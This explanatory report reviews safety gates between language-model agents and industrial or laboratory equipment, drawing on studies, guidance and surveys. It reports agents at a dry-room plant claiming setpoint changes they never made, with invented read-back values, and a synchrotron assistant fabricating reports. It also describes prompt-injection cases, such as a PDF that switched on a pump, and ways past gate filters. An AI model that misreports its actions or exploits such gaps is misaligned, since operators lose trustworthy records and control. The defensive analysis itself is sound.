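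Small changes to the input can also mislead a learned forecast. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) tested six forecasting models, including TimesFM, against such changes made deliberately. It warns that time-series data are especially open to subtle manipulation, though some design features made models more robust. Gopali and colleagues leave attacks on their forecaster to future work. Because their system does nothing unless the forecast crosses the threshold, an attacker who keeps the forecast low can prevent any response.

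False readings also cause errors in a physical formula's predictions, but the size of the error is easier to predict. In the tank example at the start, a level reading that is one cubic metre too low makes the predicted level one cubic metre too low. With a learned forecaster, there is no guarantee that the two errors will match. It may still be useful as an early warning, provided that a fixed high-level alarm does not depend on it.

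### Which gates faced an attacker who knew them

All these designs treat the language model as untrusted and leave the final decision to separate software. Misra and colleagues trace this idea to Simplex architectures, in which an advanced controller operates only while a simpler, trusted module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified backup. The newer gates mostly lack such a backup. After a refusal, SiLR waits for another proposal, the distillation gate keeps an old target, and the water-treatment system keeps monitoring.

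| Gate | What it checks | What the attackers controlled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLR | Predicted change in each violation | The model's instructions and the text it read | 17.5 to 30 milliseconds per check |
| Distillation column | Nine constraints over 30 simulated minutes | Nothing; there was no attack | Has to fit within a five-minute cycle |
| Control-room assistant | Tools, arguments, approvals and the source of numbers | Users' requests, data from tools and the availability of services | 12 to 16 milliseconds per request |
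| Water treatment | Forecast level after a proposed drain | Level readings, in fixed patterns | 1.5 to 2.5 seconds per cycle, including the language model |

None of the four was tested against an attacker who studied its exact rules and searched for a way past them. The attacks that shifted overload between lines came closest, but they exploited weaknesses in rules simpler than SiLR's.

Xia's gate for solar power systems did face an attacker who knew its settings and which meters it would read, and who chose the most promising of 18 prepared attacks for each case. These were the tailored attacks that still got 20% of unsafe requests through the repaired gate. That rose only to 23% when the attacker could also see the meter readings. The zeros for SiLR and the control-room assistant come from easier tests, so they aren't necessarily better results.

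Xia also gave two Claude models the gate as an optional tool. They used it in at least 93% of runs, and making it compulsory did not reduce the number of violations. Nearly all the remaining violations came from commands the gate had checked and approved.

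## Command checks on working equipment

Most of the simulated gates worked from the exact state of the process. On real equipment, sensors drift, commands can fail without notice, and people change settings while the software is running. Four studies from 2026 put checks between a language model and working equipment, or the software that normally controls it. Only the first used an industrial type of plant, and that plant belongs to a research institute.

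| System | Setting | What the model controlled | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-room air plant | Industrial equipment at a research institute | Real setpoints, through a PLC | None |
| Trapped-ion experiment | Laboratory | Real lasers and electronics | A campaign of 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests |
| Synchrotron (a source of intense X-rays) | Laboratory | Analysis of real data; motors on a simulated controller | 50 fixed scenarios on each of four models |
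| Sputtering machine (deposits very thin layers) | Laboratory | Real deposition runs | None |

### One route to the setpoints

A dry room is a workspace with extremely dry air. The Korea Institute of Energy Research has a plant that conditions a test chamber with commercial dry-room equipment. A PLC runs the plant, and several research groups use it every day. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents change its setpoints through a single route, on which ordinary code checked each command in this order:

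1. Is this setpoint on the list for the current run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person changed anything on the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the plant's own rules for automated changes? These set absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative caps, and a waiting time between changes.

If a command passed, the code wrote the value, read it back from the plant and recorded the result. It also recorded every refusal.

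In 14 runs, the agents had to make the chamber's air either slightly more humid or slightly warmer. Each run allowed changes to only one setpoint, and the agent had to learn which one from the refusals. Of the 61 commands that reached them, the checks passed 36 and refused 25 (41%). Fifteen of the refused commands named the wrong setpoint, nine exceeded the cumulative cap and one exceeded the maximum step.

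Eleven of the agents' 15 wrong choices were the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. A competent operator who did not know the list might have tried the same thing. The 41% therefore does not measure how dangerous the agents were, and it is not a false-block rate either.

The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. The humidity runs took 15 to 21 minutes, and the successful temperature runs took about an hour. The checks' cumulative cap of 3 °C on the supply air limited the chamber's warming to about 0.5 °C. The target was 0.6 °C, and anything from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success. One run ended after five refusals in a row because the agent kept asking for more after reaching the cap.

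Nobody changed the plant's settings during the runs, so the check for recent human action never had to stop a command. Because the checks do not predict physical effects, they rely on engineers to choose ranges within which any value is safe. This is manageable when each run allows changes to only one setpoint. If several setpoints could change at once, each change could be within its range while the combination caused trouble, just as opening two power lines can be unsafe even when opening either one alone is safe.

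### Reports of changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In the worst case, it issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it had supposedly read back. Twice, it saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. The checking code's log was correct throughout, so Joo and Kim recommend treating it as the record of what happened.

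The synchrotron system had a similar problem. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that analyses X-ray data at Argonne National Laboratory's Advanced Photon Source in the United States. When they asked models to compare two calibrations, some returned a complete report with file sizes, although the commands had never run and the files did not exist. The software now withholds any answer that contains a tool call if no tool ran, and makes the model try again. This guard reacts to an attempted call, so it might miss unsupported statements made without one, like many of those at the dry-room plant.

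Equipment interfaces can also misreport the state of the equipment. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, found that their sputtering machine's software accepted one form of power-supply command, then discarded it without logging anything. The command appeared to succeed while the supply stayed off. Reading the value back after each command should catch this, but one of the machine's readings was out of date, so an agent could not see that a run had failed to start.

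These reliability faults also matter for security. In the web-page tests described earlier, the agent's final reply looked harmless after most successful attacks. An operator who relies on the assistant's account of its own actions could therefore miss an attack, but a log from the gate would show the command.

### A filter for code, under attack

The dry-room agents could only propose numbers. At Duke University, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, let Claude Opus 4.8 write whole programs for an experiment that traps ions (charged atoms or molecules) and controls them with lasers. Because the danger can lie inside a program, their filter tries each one out before it reaches the equipment:

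1. A check of the program's text looks for forbidden operations, such as attempts to run commands on the host computer.
2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the program and lists every hardware operation it would perform.
3. The filter compares each frequency, voltage and other setting with limits that the operator chose for that device.
4. If everything passes, the filter issues a token, a permit that works once and only for that exact program.

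A person must issue the token for sensitive actions, such as switching off the field that holds the ions. The filter fails closed, so when the simulator is unreachable, a person decides. The agent cannot operate the most hazardous equipment, because the filter blocks every command to operate the gas valve and the oven that supplies atoms is not connected to the agent.

The simulator follows only one path through each program. For example, it sets every light measurement to zero, so it does not test what a program does after a bright reading. The text check rejects programs that visibly branch on a measurement, but it can miss a branch written less directly.

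Wang and colleagues attacked the same filter on live control hardware at the University of Maryland, using scripts written by a language model or by hand. The filter blocked every script that openly commanded a value beyond a set limit, even if the excess built up over many repetitions. No token worked twice or for a different call. All 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set passed. If those scripts are representative, the rate of false blocks is probably below about 0.5%.

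Some attacks passed, and the study describes three remaining gaps. The text check cannot recognise every way of writing a forbidden operation, the simulator does not reproduce every feature of the devices, and one route can run a file before the filter has reviewed it. The first gap is an instance of the theoretical limit on judging programs from their text. The third violates the reference monitor's condition that every action pass through the check, which makes it more serious for a plant but also easier to fix.

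The study treats other approvals as the operator's responsibility. If the operator tightens a limit, for instance, a program that passed under the old limit can still run until somebody clears its stored approval. The study is inconsistent about devices without configured limits. In the design section, the filter blocks them and refers the decision to a person, but the results list them among the cases that pass. Anyone adapting the design for a plant would have to resolve this first.

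Every attack script that passed used an indirect way of writing code that never appeared in the legitimate calibration scripts. Wang and colleagues therefore propose allowing only familiar forms of code. This rule would have separated these attacks from the legitimate scripts in their data, but nobody has yet tried to write attacks using only the familiar forms. They do not claim resistance to determined attackers. Each script came with a predicted outcome, which fits a systematic survey of the filter better than a test against an attacker who learns from refusals. Even so, this is the most thorough attack on a command check among the four systems.

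### The same rules in code and in a prompt

The synchrotron assistant can also move motors that position equipment in the X-ray beam. Before a command goes out, server code checks the motor's position limits, its limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and the duration of any continuous motion. Tripathi and colleagues tested these five checks with 50 dangerous requests on each of four models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5 family and one each from Anthropic and Google. None of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command, but 15 of 200 (7.5%) did when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

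The motor controller was simulated, so no real motor moved. The zero result also follows largely from the design, as the study acknowledges, because the code blocks whatever its rules forbid. This does not fully explain the result for requests to move several motors at once, because none of the five checks, as described, covers combinations of motors. The study does not establish whether a check blocked those requests or the model itself declined them.

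Of the 15 failures, nine were very large single moves, four were positions out of range, and only one came from prompt injection. Putting rules in code thus helped mostly by stopping plainly bad requests, as with the power grid gate that caught its agent's own mistakes.

### Valid recipes and ruined mirrors

The sputtering machine, at Zhejiang University in China, makes X-ray mirrors by depositing alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, each a few nanometres thick or less. An agent running first on Claude Opus 5 and then on Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the recipes, which specify how long to deposit each layer. The machine's control application has three permission tiers: reading, running recipes and direct control. It rechecks the tier at every command and applies the same interlocks to the agent as to a person at the control panel.

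A PLC runs the vacuum equipment, and the agent's workstation can read the vacuum's state but cannot command the equipment. This boundary is strong because nothing the agent writes on the workstation can change it. The boundary around the gas supply is less clear, since Penkov and colleagues describe the supply in one place as equally out of reach and in another as accessible from both sides.

Three errors passed all these checks. One recipe ran in full on an empty holder. Another passed validation with no warnings but produced two mirrors whose layer spacing was about 20% too large, because the laboratory's record of the carbon deposition rate was wrong. The third error was a base layer that came out at about 13 nanometres instead of the planned 19.7. Measurements after the runs revealed all three. The agent then used those measurements to correct the spacing, first to within 2.26% of the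 target and then to within 0.79%.

None of these errors involved an attacker, but a tampered calibration record could have had the same effect as the wrong one, and every command would still have been valid. The laboratory gave the agent no write access to those records and no way to alter or select the measurements used to score its work. The restriction on measurements is useful wherever a plant judges an agent by its results.

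The study reports that nobody deliberately attacked the machine's safety layer. The paper discloses a conflict of interest: Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. It also lists 16 defects in the interface and its surroundings. Separately, it warns that shutdown after an aborted run took about 30 seconds, so the machine was not yet safe when the abort command returned.

### What ordinary running can measure

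Deployments like these show that a language model can do useful work through a narrow, checked interface. The sputtering agent's model use cost $42.28, a small expense compared with the human effort. People amended its instructions seven times, cleaned and loaded the glass to be coated before each session, and measured every mirror. The trapped-ion agent completed four of its five calibration stages without operator advice, but needed repeated guidance with the harder task of cancelling magnetic interference from the power lines.

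Such runs give almost no information about resistance to a determined attacker. In ordinary use, the checks face the commands that a helpful model proposes. An attacker looks for a harmful command that passes, and that command might never come up in years of normal work. The 36 commands that passed at the dry-room plant are evidence that the checks allow useful changes, but even 36,000 would not show that the checks stop sabotage. Deliberate attacks on the checks, repeated after each refusal, would provide evidence about their resistance to sabotage.

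### Limits outside the model's reach

Engineers who work on these systems repeatedly advise enforcing limits in firmware, the software built into a device, or in the control layer that all programs use to reach the device. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on deployments at the Advanced Photon Source, recommends this and treats checks in the assistant's tools as the second choice. In either place, a request outside the limits should fail closed before it reaches the hardware.

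An agent may have more than one route to a device. A check inside one tool doesn't stop a script written by the agent from opening its own connection to the motor. A limit in the motor's controller applies to commands from the tool, the script or a person at a keyboard. For existing equipment, Du and colleagues suggest a separate gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read a named set of values and write only to the few its task requires, and changing the agent's code cannot lift this restriction.

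Du and colleagues also describe a tool server that shows why it matters which component checks commands. If the server receives a command to move a device during a measurement, the facility's queue software rejects the command. But the queue cannot check commands that reach the device by another route. The tool server also has no approval step, because its designers leave approval to whatever assistant connects to it. An assistant without an approval step would move equipment without anyone's review.

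A controller also has direct access to the machine's current state, which the text of a command leaves out. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) give the example of a request to run a machine at 100 revolutions a minute, which is safe when the light curtain, a beam that detects people, is clear and unsafe when something blocks it. They tested four open models on 15 such commands, each in one safe and one unsafe state. Without the machine's state, no model could reliably tell the two cases apart, even when it had the rules. With the state, the best model got both answers right for 13 of the 15 commands, and the worst for none.

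A simple program got all 15 right, but this was guaranteed because its rules also defined the correct answers. The models ran no commands on equipment. The test still supports leaving such decisions to code that reads the light curtain directly. Some designs have no such code between the model and the controller. Taukoor and colleagues cite an industrial spray-coating machine on which a language model changes values without a safety check, although the machine's developers note that one could be added.

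Cheap devices may lack the memory for much checking. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) therefore puts the checks in a program on the host computer, and the device normally trusts whatever that program sends. In a test built around a smart lamp rather than industrial equipment, the program refused all 138 calls for a restart that the model had no permission to make. It also refused 125 of 160 calls (78%) produced by prompt injection. Most of the other 35 put the attacker's text in the lamp's label, where it met the rules on length and characters. An attacker who reaches the device directly could also bypass the host's checks, unless the device uses an optional check of its own.

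A model that writes a PLC's program can change the limits in it. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, connected a programming assistant to a real sorting machine at a German research facility. The machine pushes coloured metal discs off a conveyor belt. The assistant can give advice, write code, compile it and load it into the PLC, but an engineer must start each compilation and confirm each load. They report no attack test and have yet to measure how well the system works. Successful compilation shows only that the code is well formed, so an engineer who approves on that basis could load a program with a safety limit missing. A plant could prevent this by keeping its limits in a separate controller that the assistant cannot program.

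Firmware limits tend to be broad because they have to allow everything the device might legitimately do. In the tank example, the pump's own range would permit the flow that causes the spill. Firmware limits work best as a fixed outer boundary, with a consequence gate to check commands whose safety depends on the rest of the process.

### Removing write access

Removing the model's write access is a simpler way to protect equipment. In the 2025 demonstration, hidden text in an emailed PDF led an assistant to switch on a pump in a mock-up SCADA system. Afterwards, veganmosfet advised making assistants read-only by default, requiring explicit confirmation of any action, and allowing write access to critical infrastructure only under strict controls. The engineer in the scenario had tired of confirmation requests and told the software to accept them all, so confirmation protects a plant only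 if users cannot approve every request in advance.

A read-only assistant cannot do what the dry-room agents did, though it can still give an operator bad advice. Many of the uses that vendors offer, such as searching maintenance logs or summarising alarms, need no write access. Removing it for those uses loses no function and prevents a hostile document from controlling a pump directly through the assistant. When a task does justify write access, the gateway that Du and colleagues describe lets a plant open single setpoints for writing.

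### Incidents in real plants

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a prompt injection against a language model in a working plant. In the known cases that combine AI with attacks on plants, the attackers instead used the models as tools. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to identify and target the control systems of a municipal water utility in Mexico. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that US agencies warned in August about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs.

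Most attacks on industrial companies are more conventional. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers security company Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks from the second quarter of 2026. Most involved phishing, backdoors or ransomware. The few that reached machinery differed mainly in how well the attacker understood it.

The absence of reported prompt injections is weak evidence of safety, because few plants seem to have given a language model write access. An incident could also be hard to recognise, because the harmful command would come from an authorised assistant. Investigators would need both the gate's log and the text the model had read to trace the command to an attacker.

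## What government guidance and practitioners say

There is no public record of a prompt injection in a working plant, so government advice is expert judgement based on research and experience with other attacks. Interviews and surveys record what the people who protect plants believe about their sites, but do not measure how those sites would perform under attack.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

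The broadest official advice is the guidance that CISA published on 3 December 2025 with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, as well as two others from the United States. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote it in collaboration with the rest. It is voluntary and has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks in a plant.
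2. Consider whether AI suits the task better than established technology.
3. Set up governance, and test the AI thoroughly.
4. Build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the AI and the systems that use it.

The agencies' firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI can invent plausible but false information. They mean physical safety, so the warning clearly covers a model that decides when to shut down a reactor. Whether it covers ordinary setpoints is less clear. Raising a pump's flow from 40 to 70 cubic metres an hour, for example, is a routine production decision unless the tank is about to overflow. The agencies' stated reason is unreliability, which an attacker makes worse by deliberately causing an error at the worst moment.

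For other decisions, the agencies advise plants to limit AI's ability to actively control equipment without a human in the loop. A model may still propose commands. An industry executive quoted by SecurityBrief US approved of CISA's advice to keep AI away from plant networks but wanted a stronger stance.

The table applies the main technical recommendations to the tank from the work-order example.

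| Recommendation | Possible use at the tank | What the plant must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Push data out of the plant network without giving the AI lasting access back in | The plant sends out the level and flow every minute, and the assistant cannot connect to the pump | Whether any route for commands should remain |
| Keep a human in the loop for critical actions | An operator approves each large change in flow | Which actions are critical, and what the operator must check |
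| Test on separate equipment before production | Engineers feed tampered work orders to an assistant connected to a copy of the controls | How many attacks to try, and how many may succeed |
| Maintain a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour | The plant keeps a backup of its normal settings | The thresholds, and when to restore the backup |
| Revert to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails | The PLC holds the flow at 40 cubic metres an hour without the assistant | How poor the AI's performance must be before the switch |

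A text filter can block a suspicious work order, but it cannot restore a setpoint or keep the pump running after someone disconnects the assistant. The agencies include inspection of prompts and outputs as part of preventing data leaks. They also name prompt injection as a risk but do not set out specific defences against it.

Like read-only access, a one-way flow of data out of the plant would still allow the assistant to give an operator bad advice.

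The guidance is hard to test against because it lacks thresholds. In a fictional example about generator maintenance, the agencies set targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and cap network bandwidth use at 80%, but they require only that false alarms be "rare". There is also no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of red-team attempts. A plant that tried ten fixed attacks and one that hired people to attack for a month could both say that they had followed the advice on testing. Thresholds would have to vary between plants, but the agencies could have required each plant to write down its own.

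### Official advice on prompt injection

Five days later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the nine agencies, published a blog post by David C, its technical director for platforms research. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* warned developers against the familiar comparison between the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a website expects data, such as a name, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to keep instructions and data apart.

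David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and concludes that language models may be unsuitable where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Developers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can, and work out the worst result. They can do this without estimating how easily someone could mislead the model. If the assistant can set the tank's pump anywhere between 0 and 90 cubic metres an hour, a flow of 90 would fill the tank in 48 minutes if the safety system did not close the inlet after 42. A flow of zero would empty the tank in 90 minutes, and a safety system that guards only against overfilling would not react.

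The post recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. It also supports a rule from an online discussion that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant reading a contractor's work order could change only what the contractor may change. The plant would have to know who wrote each document, which is difficult when several people have edited it.

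David C warns against filters that search for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword a text in endless ways. He also warns against products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection. This advice agrees with the adaptive tests on general-purpose agents but does not independently confirm them, because the post links to those tests. The post also cites CaMeL, the design that separates planning from untrusted text.

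The post also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. In a plant, such failures may be too common to reveal an attack by themselves. At the Korean dry-room plant, the checks refused 25 of 61 commands when nobody was attacking. A sudden rise in refusals after the assistant reads a particular document would be a better sign of an attack.

### Zones, privileges and separate safety systems

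Much of this advice applies older, general principles of industrial security set out in NIST's guide and IEC 62443, an international series of standards. IEC 62443 groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and treats the connections between zones as conduits that need their own protection. An assistant that reads email and adjusts a pump would connect the business zone to the control zone. To keep these zones separate, a plant can run the model in the business zone, or in a buffer zone between the two, and send any commands through a single conduit with a gate.

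A May 2026 column in Food Engineering similarly advises keeping AI off core control networks and passing its insights in through one-way links or brokered interfaces. A one-way link into the control network can still deliver a dangerous setpoint if software there automatically acts on the AI's recommendations.

The principle of least privilege gives each person or program only the access its work requires. Plants usually assign access to an account, which has the same rights whichever document its user is reading. That suits an engineer better than a language model, which may follow instructions in the document. The NCSC's rule adjusts the model's access according to where the text came from. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, investigators might not be able to tell whether an operator or the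 assistant changed a setpoint.

Keeping the safety instrumented system separate means giving a language model no way to change the system's limits or programs. An assistant that writes PLC code may need particular care, because engineers sometimes program the safety system from the same workstation. A read-only link to the safety system is less dangerous, but the assistant could still misreport an alarm.

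NIST released a draft fourth revision of its guide on 21 September 2026 and took comments until 30 November. The main changes include more advice on network monitoring and on zero trust, the principle that a system should not trust a request merely because it comes from inside the network. NIST does not list AI among the changes. Zero trust still suits a gate well, because an assistant's computer can be genuine and properly logged in while the model on it follows an attacker's instructions.

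### Why plants make little use of AI detection

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who protect these systems, partly to learn why few plants use AI to detect attacks. They asked mainly about AI that raises alarms, not assistants that issue commands. The interviewees' work also included coordinating operators' responses and improving alarm rules, and they often struggled with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosing the cause of an alarm. Barriers to using AI included limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. Eighteen interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are.

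Fung and colleagues recommend tools that help with diagnosis, and pilot projects in which practitioners can see how a model works. In an earlier poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested methods for identifying which sensor or actuator an attacker has manipulated. The methods generally performed well in more than 200 simulated attacks on a chemical plant, but they were less accurate for actuators that are only on or off, and early in an attack, when operators would have the most time to act on the explanations.

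A language-model assistant that explains alarms would help with diagnosis, but hostile text could corrupt its explanations, as in the study of poisoned security logs. Staff may accept a false explanation, or ignore correct warnings because they distrust the assistant.

False alarms can quickly make staff lose trust in a warning system. In *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), an interview study of industrial companies, three participants received emails about possible anomalies and came to ignore them because so many were false. Staff could also come to ignore the doubtful cases a filter sends them if many of them are false alarms.

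Nozomi Networks and BlastWave's *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 87.7% of survey respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for plant security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for multiple security purposes. Both companies sponsored the survey and sell security products.

### Running the plant without the assistant

Official guidance recommends manual operation as the last stage of fallback, but few practitioners are confident in it. SANS (2026), which trains security staff, surveyed 696 industrial practitioners. Only 15% said their critical processes could safely run by hand for more than 48 hours without central control, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026). Another 34% said they were partly capable of this, and 40% did not know.

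In a separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. The contrast between the surveys is weaker than it looks because, as Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, they asked different questions and SANS did not disclose how many executives took part. Thirty-eight percent of the executives expected to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, which is much easier than running the plant by hand.

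Other surveys give higher figures. In a SANS survey of the water sector, 61% of respondents had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked. In a broader SANS survey in 2023, 56% had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode. The 15% figure is for running two days without central control, which is a higher standard than having such a plan, so the difference between 56% and 15% is not evidence of a decline.

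The 15% is also not the share of plants that could manage without a language model. If the assistant only proposes setpoints, staff can disconnect it and leave the PLCs and SCADA software running, which is how most plants worked until recently. Staff need to run the plant fully by hand only if an attack also disables or corrupts the conventional controls, for example through PLC code that an assistant drafted.

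Disconnecting an assistant will become harder as staff come to depend on it. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk, and only 29% tested their resilience plans at least once a year. A plant could include the assistant in those tests by switching it off for a shift and recording which tasks staff can no longer do. The plant would also need the right to switch the assistant off. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to specify when they can disable AI features, and to ask whether a product works without a constant connection to the vendor.

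### What an operator can check before approving a command

Human approval is central to the official advice. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect operators to supply context and catch AI errors. Besides the over-reliance described earlier, the agencies warn that false alarms increase operators' mental workload. They do not estimate how many bad commands an operator would catch.

The operator's workload depends on the number of requests. At the plant with 500 legitimate commands a day, an assistant that proposed all of them would send an operator about 21 requests an hour. A common benchmark in alarm management is about six alarms an hour for each operator. At two minutes per request, checking them all would take 16 hours and 40 minutes a day. If a gate approved routine changes and referred only 5% of requests to the operator, checking would take 50 minutes a day.

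Harmful requests would also be rare. If one proposal in 10,000 were harmful, the operator would see one about every 20 days, after thousands of sound ones. Approval can then easily become a habit. The engineer in the SCADA demonstration had already told the software to accept every request.

Guidance on alarms suggests what an approval request should contain. *From alarm floods to actionable alerts*, in Processing Magazine, recommends that each alarm tell the operator the cause, the right response, the time available and the consequence of doing nothing. A request to "raise the flow to 70" gives only the action, but the operator also needs to know that the tank now holds 60 cubic metres and would be full in 80 minutes. These figures should come from the gate or directly from sensors, not from the assistant.

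Accurate software can still display false readings if attackers manipulate its data. Help Net Security reports that attackers that US agencies believe are linked to Iran have targeted PLCs in the water, energy and government sectors since at least March 2026, and have manipulated the data on operators' screens. No language model was involved, but an operator who used such a screen to approve a model's commands would be relying on the attacker's numbers, and so would a gate that used the same readings. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. For example, a worker who looks at a tank's sight glass can catch a false level reading that got past both the gate and the control-room operators.

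No published trial appears to have had plant operators approve or refuse a language model's commands while an attacker tried to corrupt those commands. The tests of the Greek grid assistant and the simulated nuclear control room used software in place of the human approver. The dispatchers' mistake before the European blackout of 2006 shows that even trained staff can misjudge a command. A plant that relies on operator approval could insert harmful test commands and measure what share its operators catch, with software that blocks those commands from the equipment even if an operator approves them.

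Operator approval is most useful for checks that a gate cannmake, such as whether a flow within the tank's limits would ruin the mixture. The operator may know that nobody planned a larger batch, or can phone the planner to ask. The operator has time to call when a tank is filling slowly, but not when voltage on a power grid is rising rapidly.
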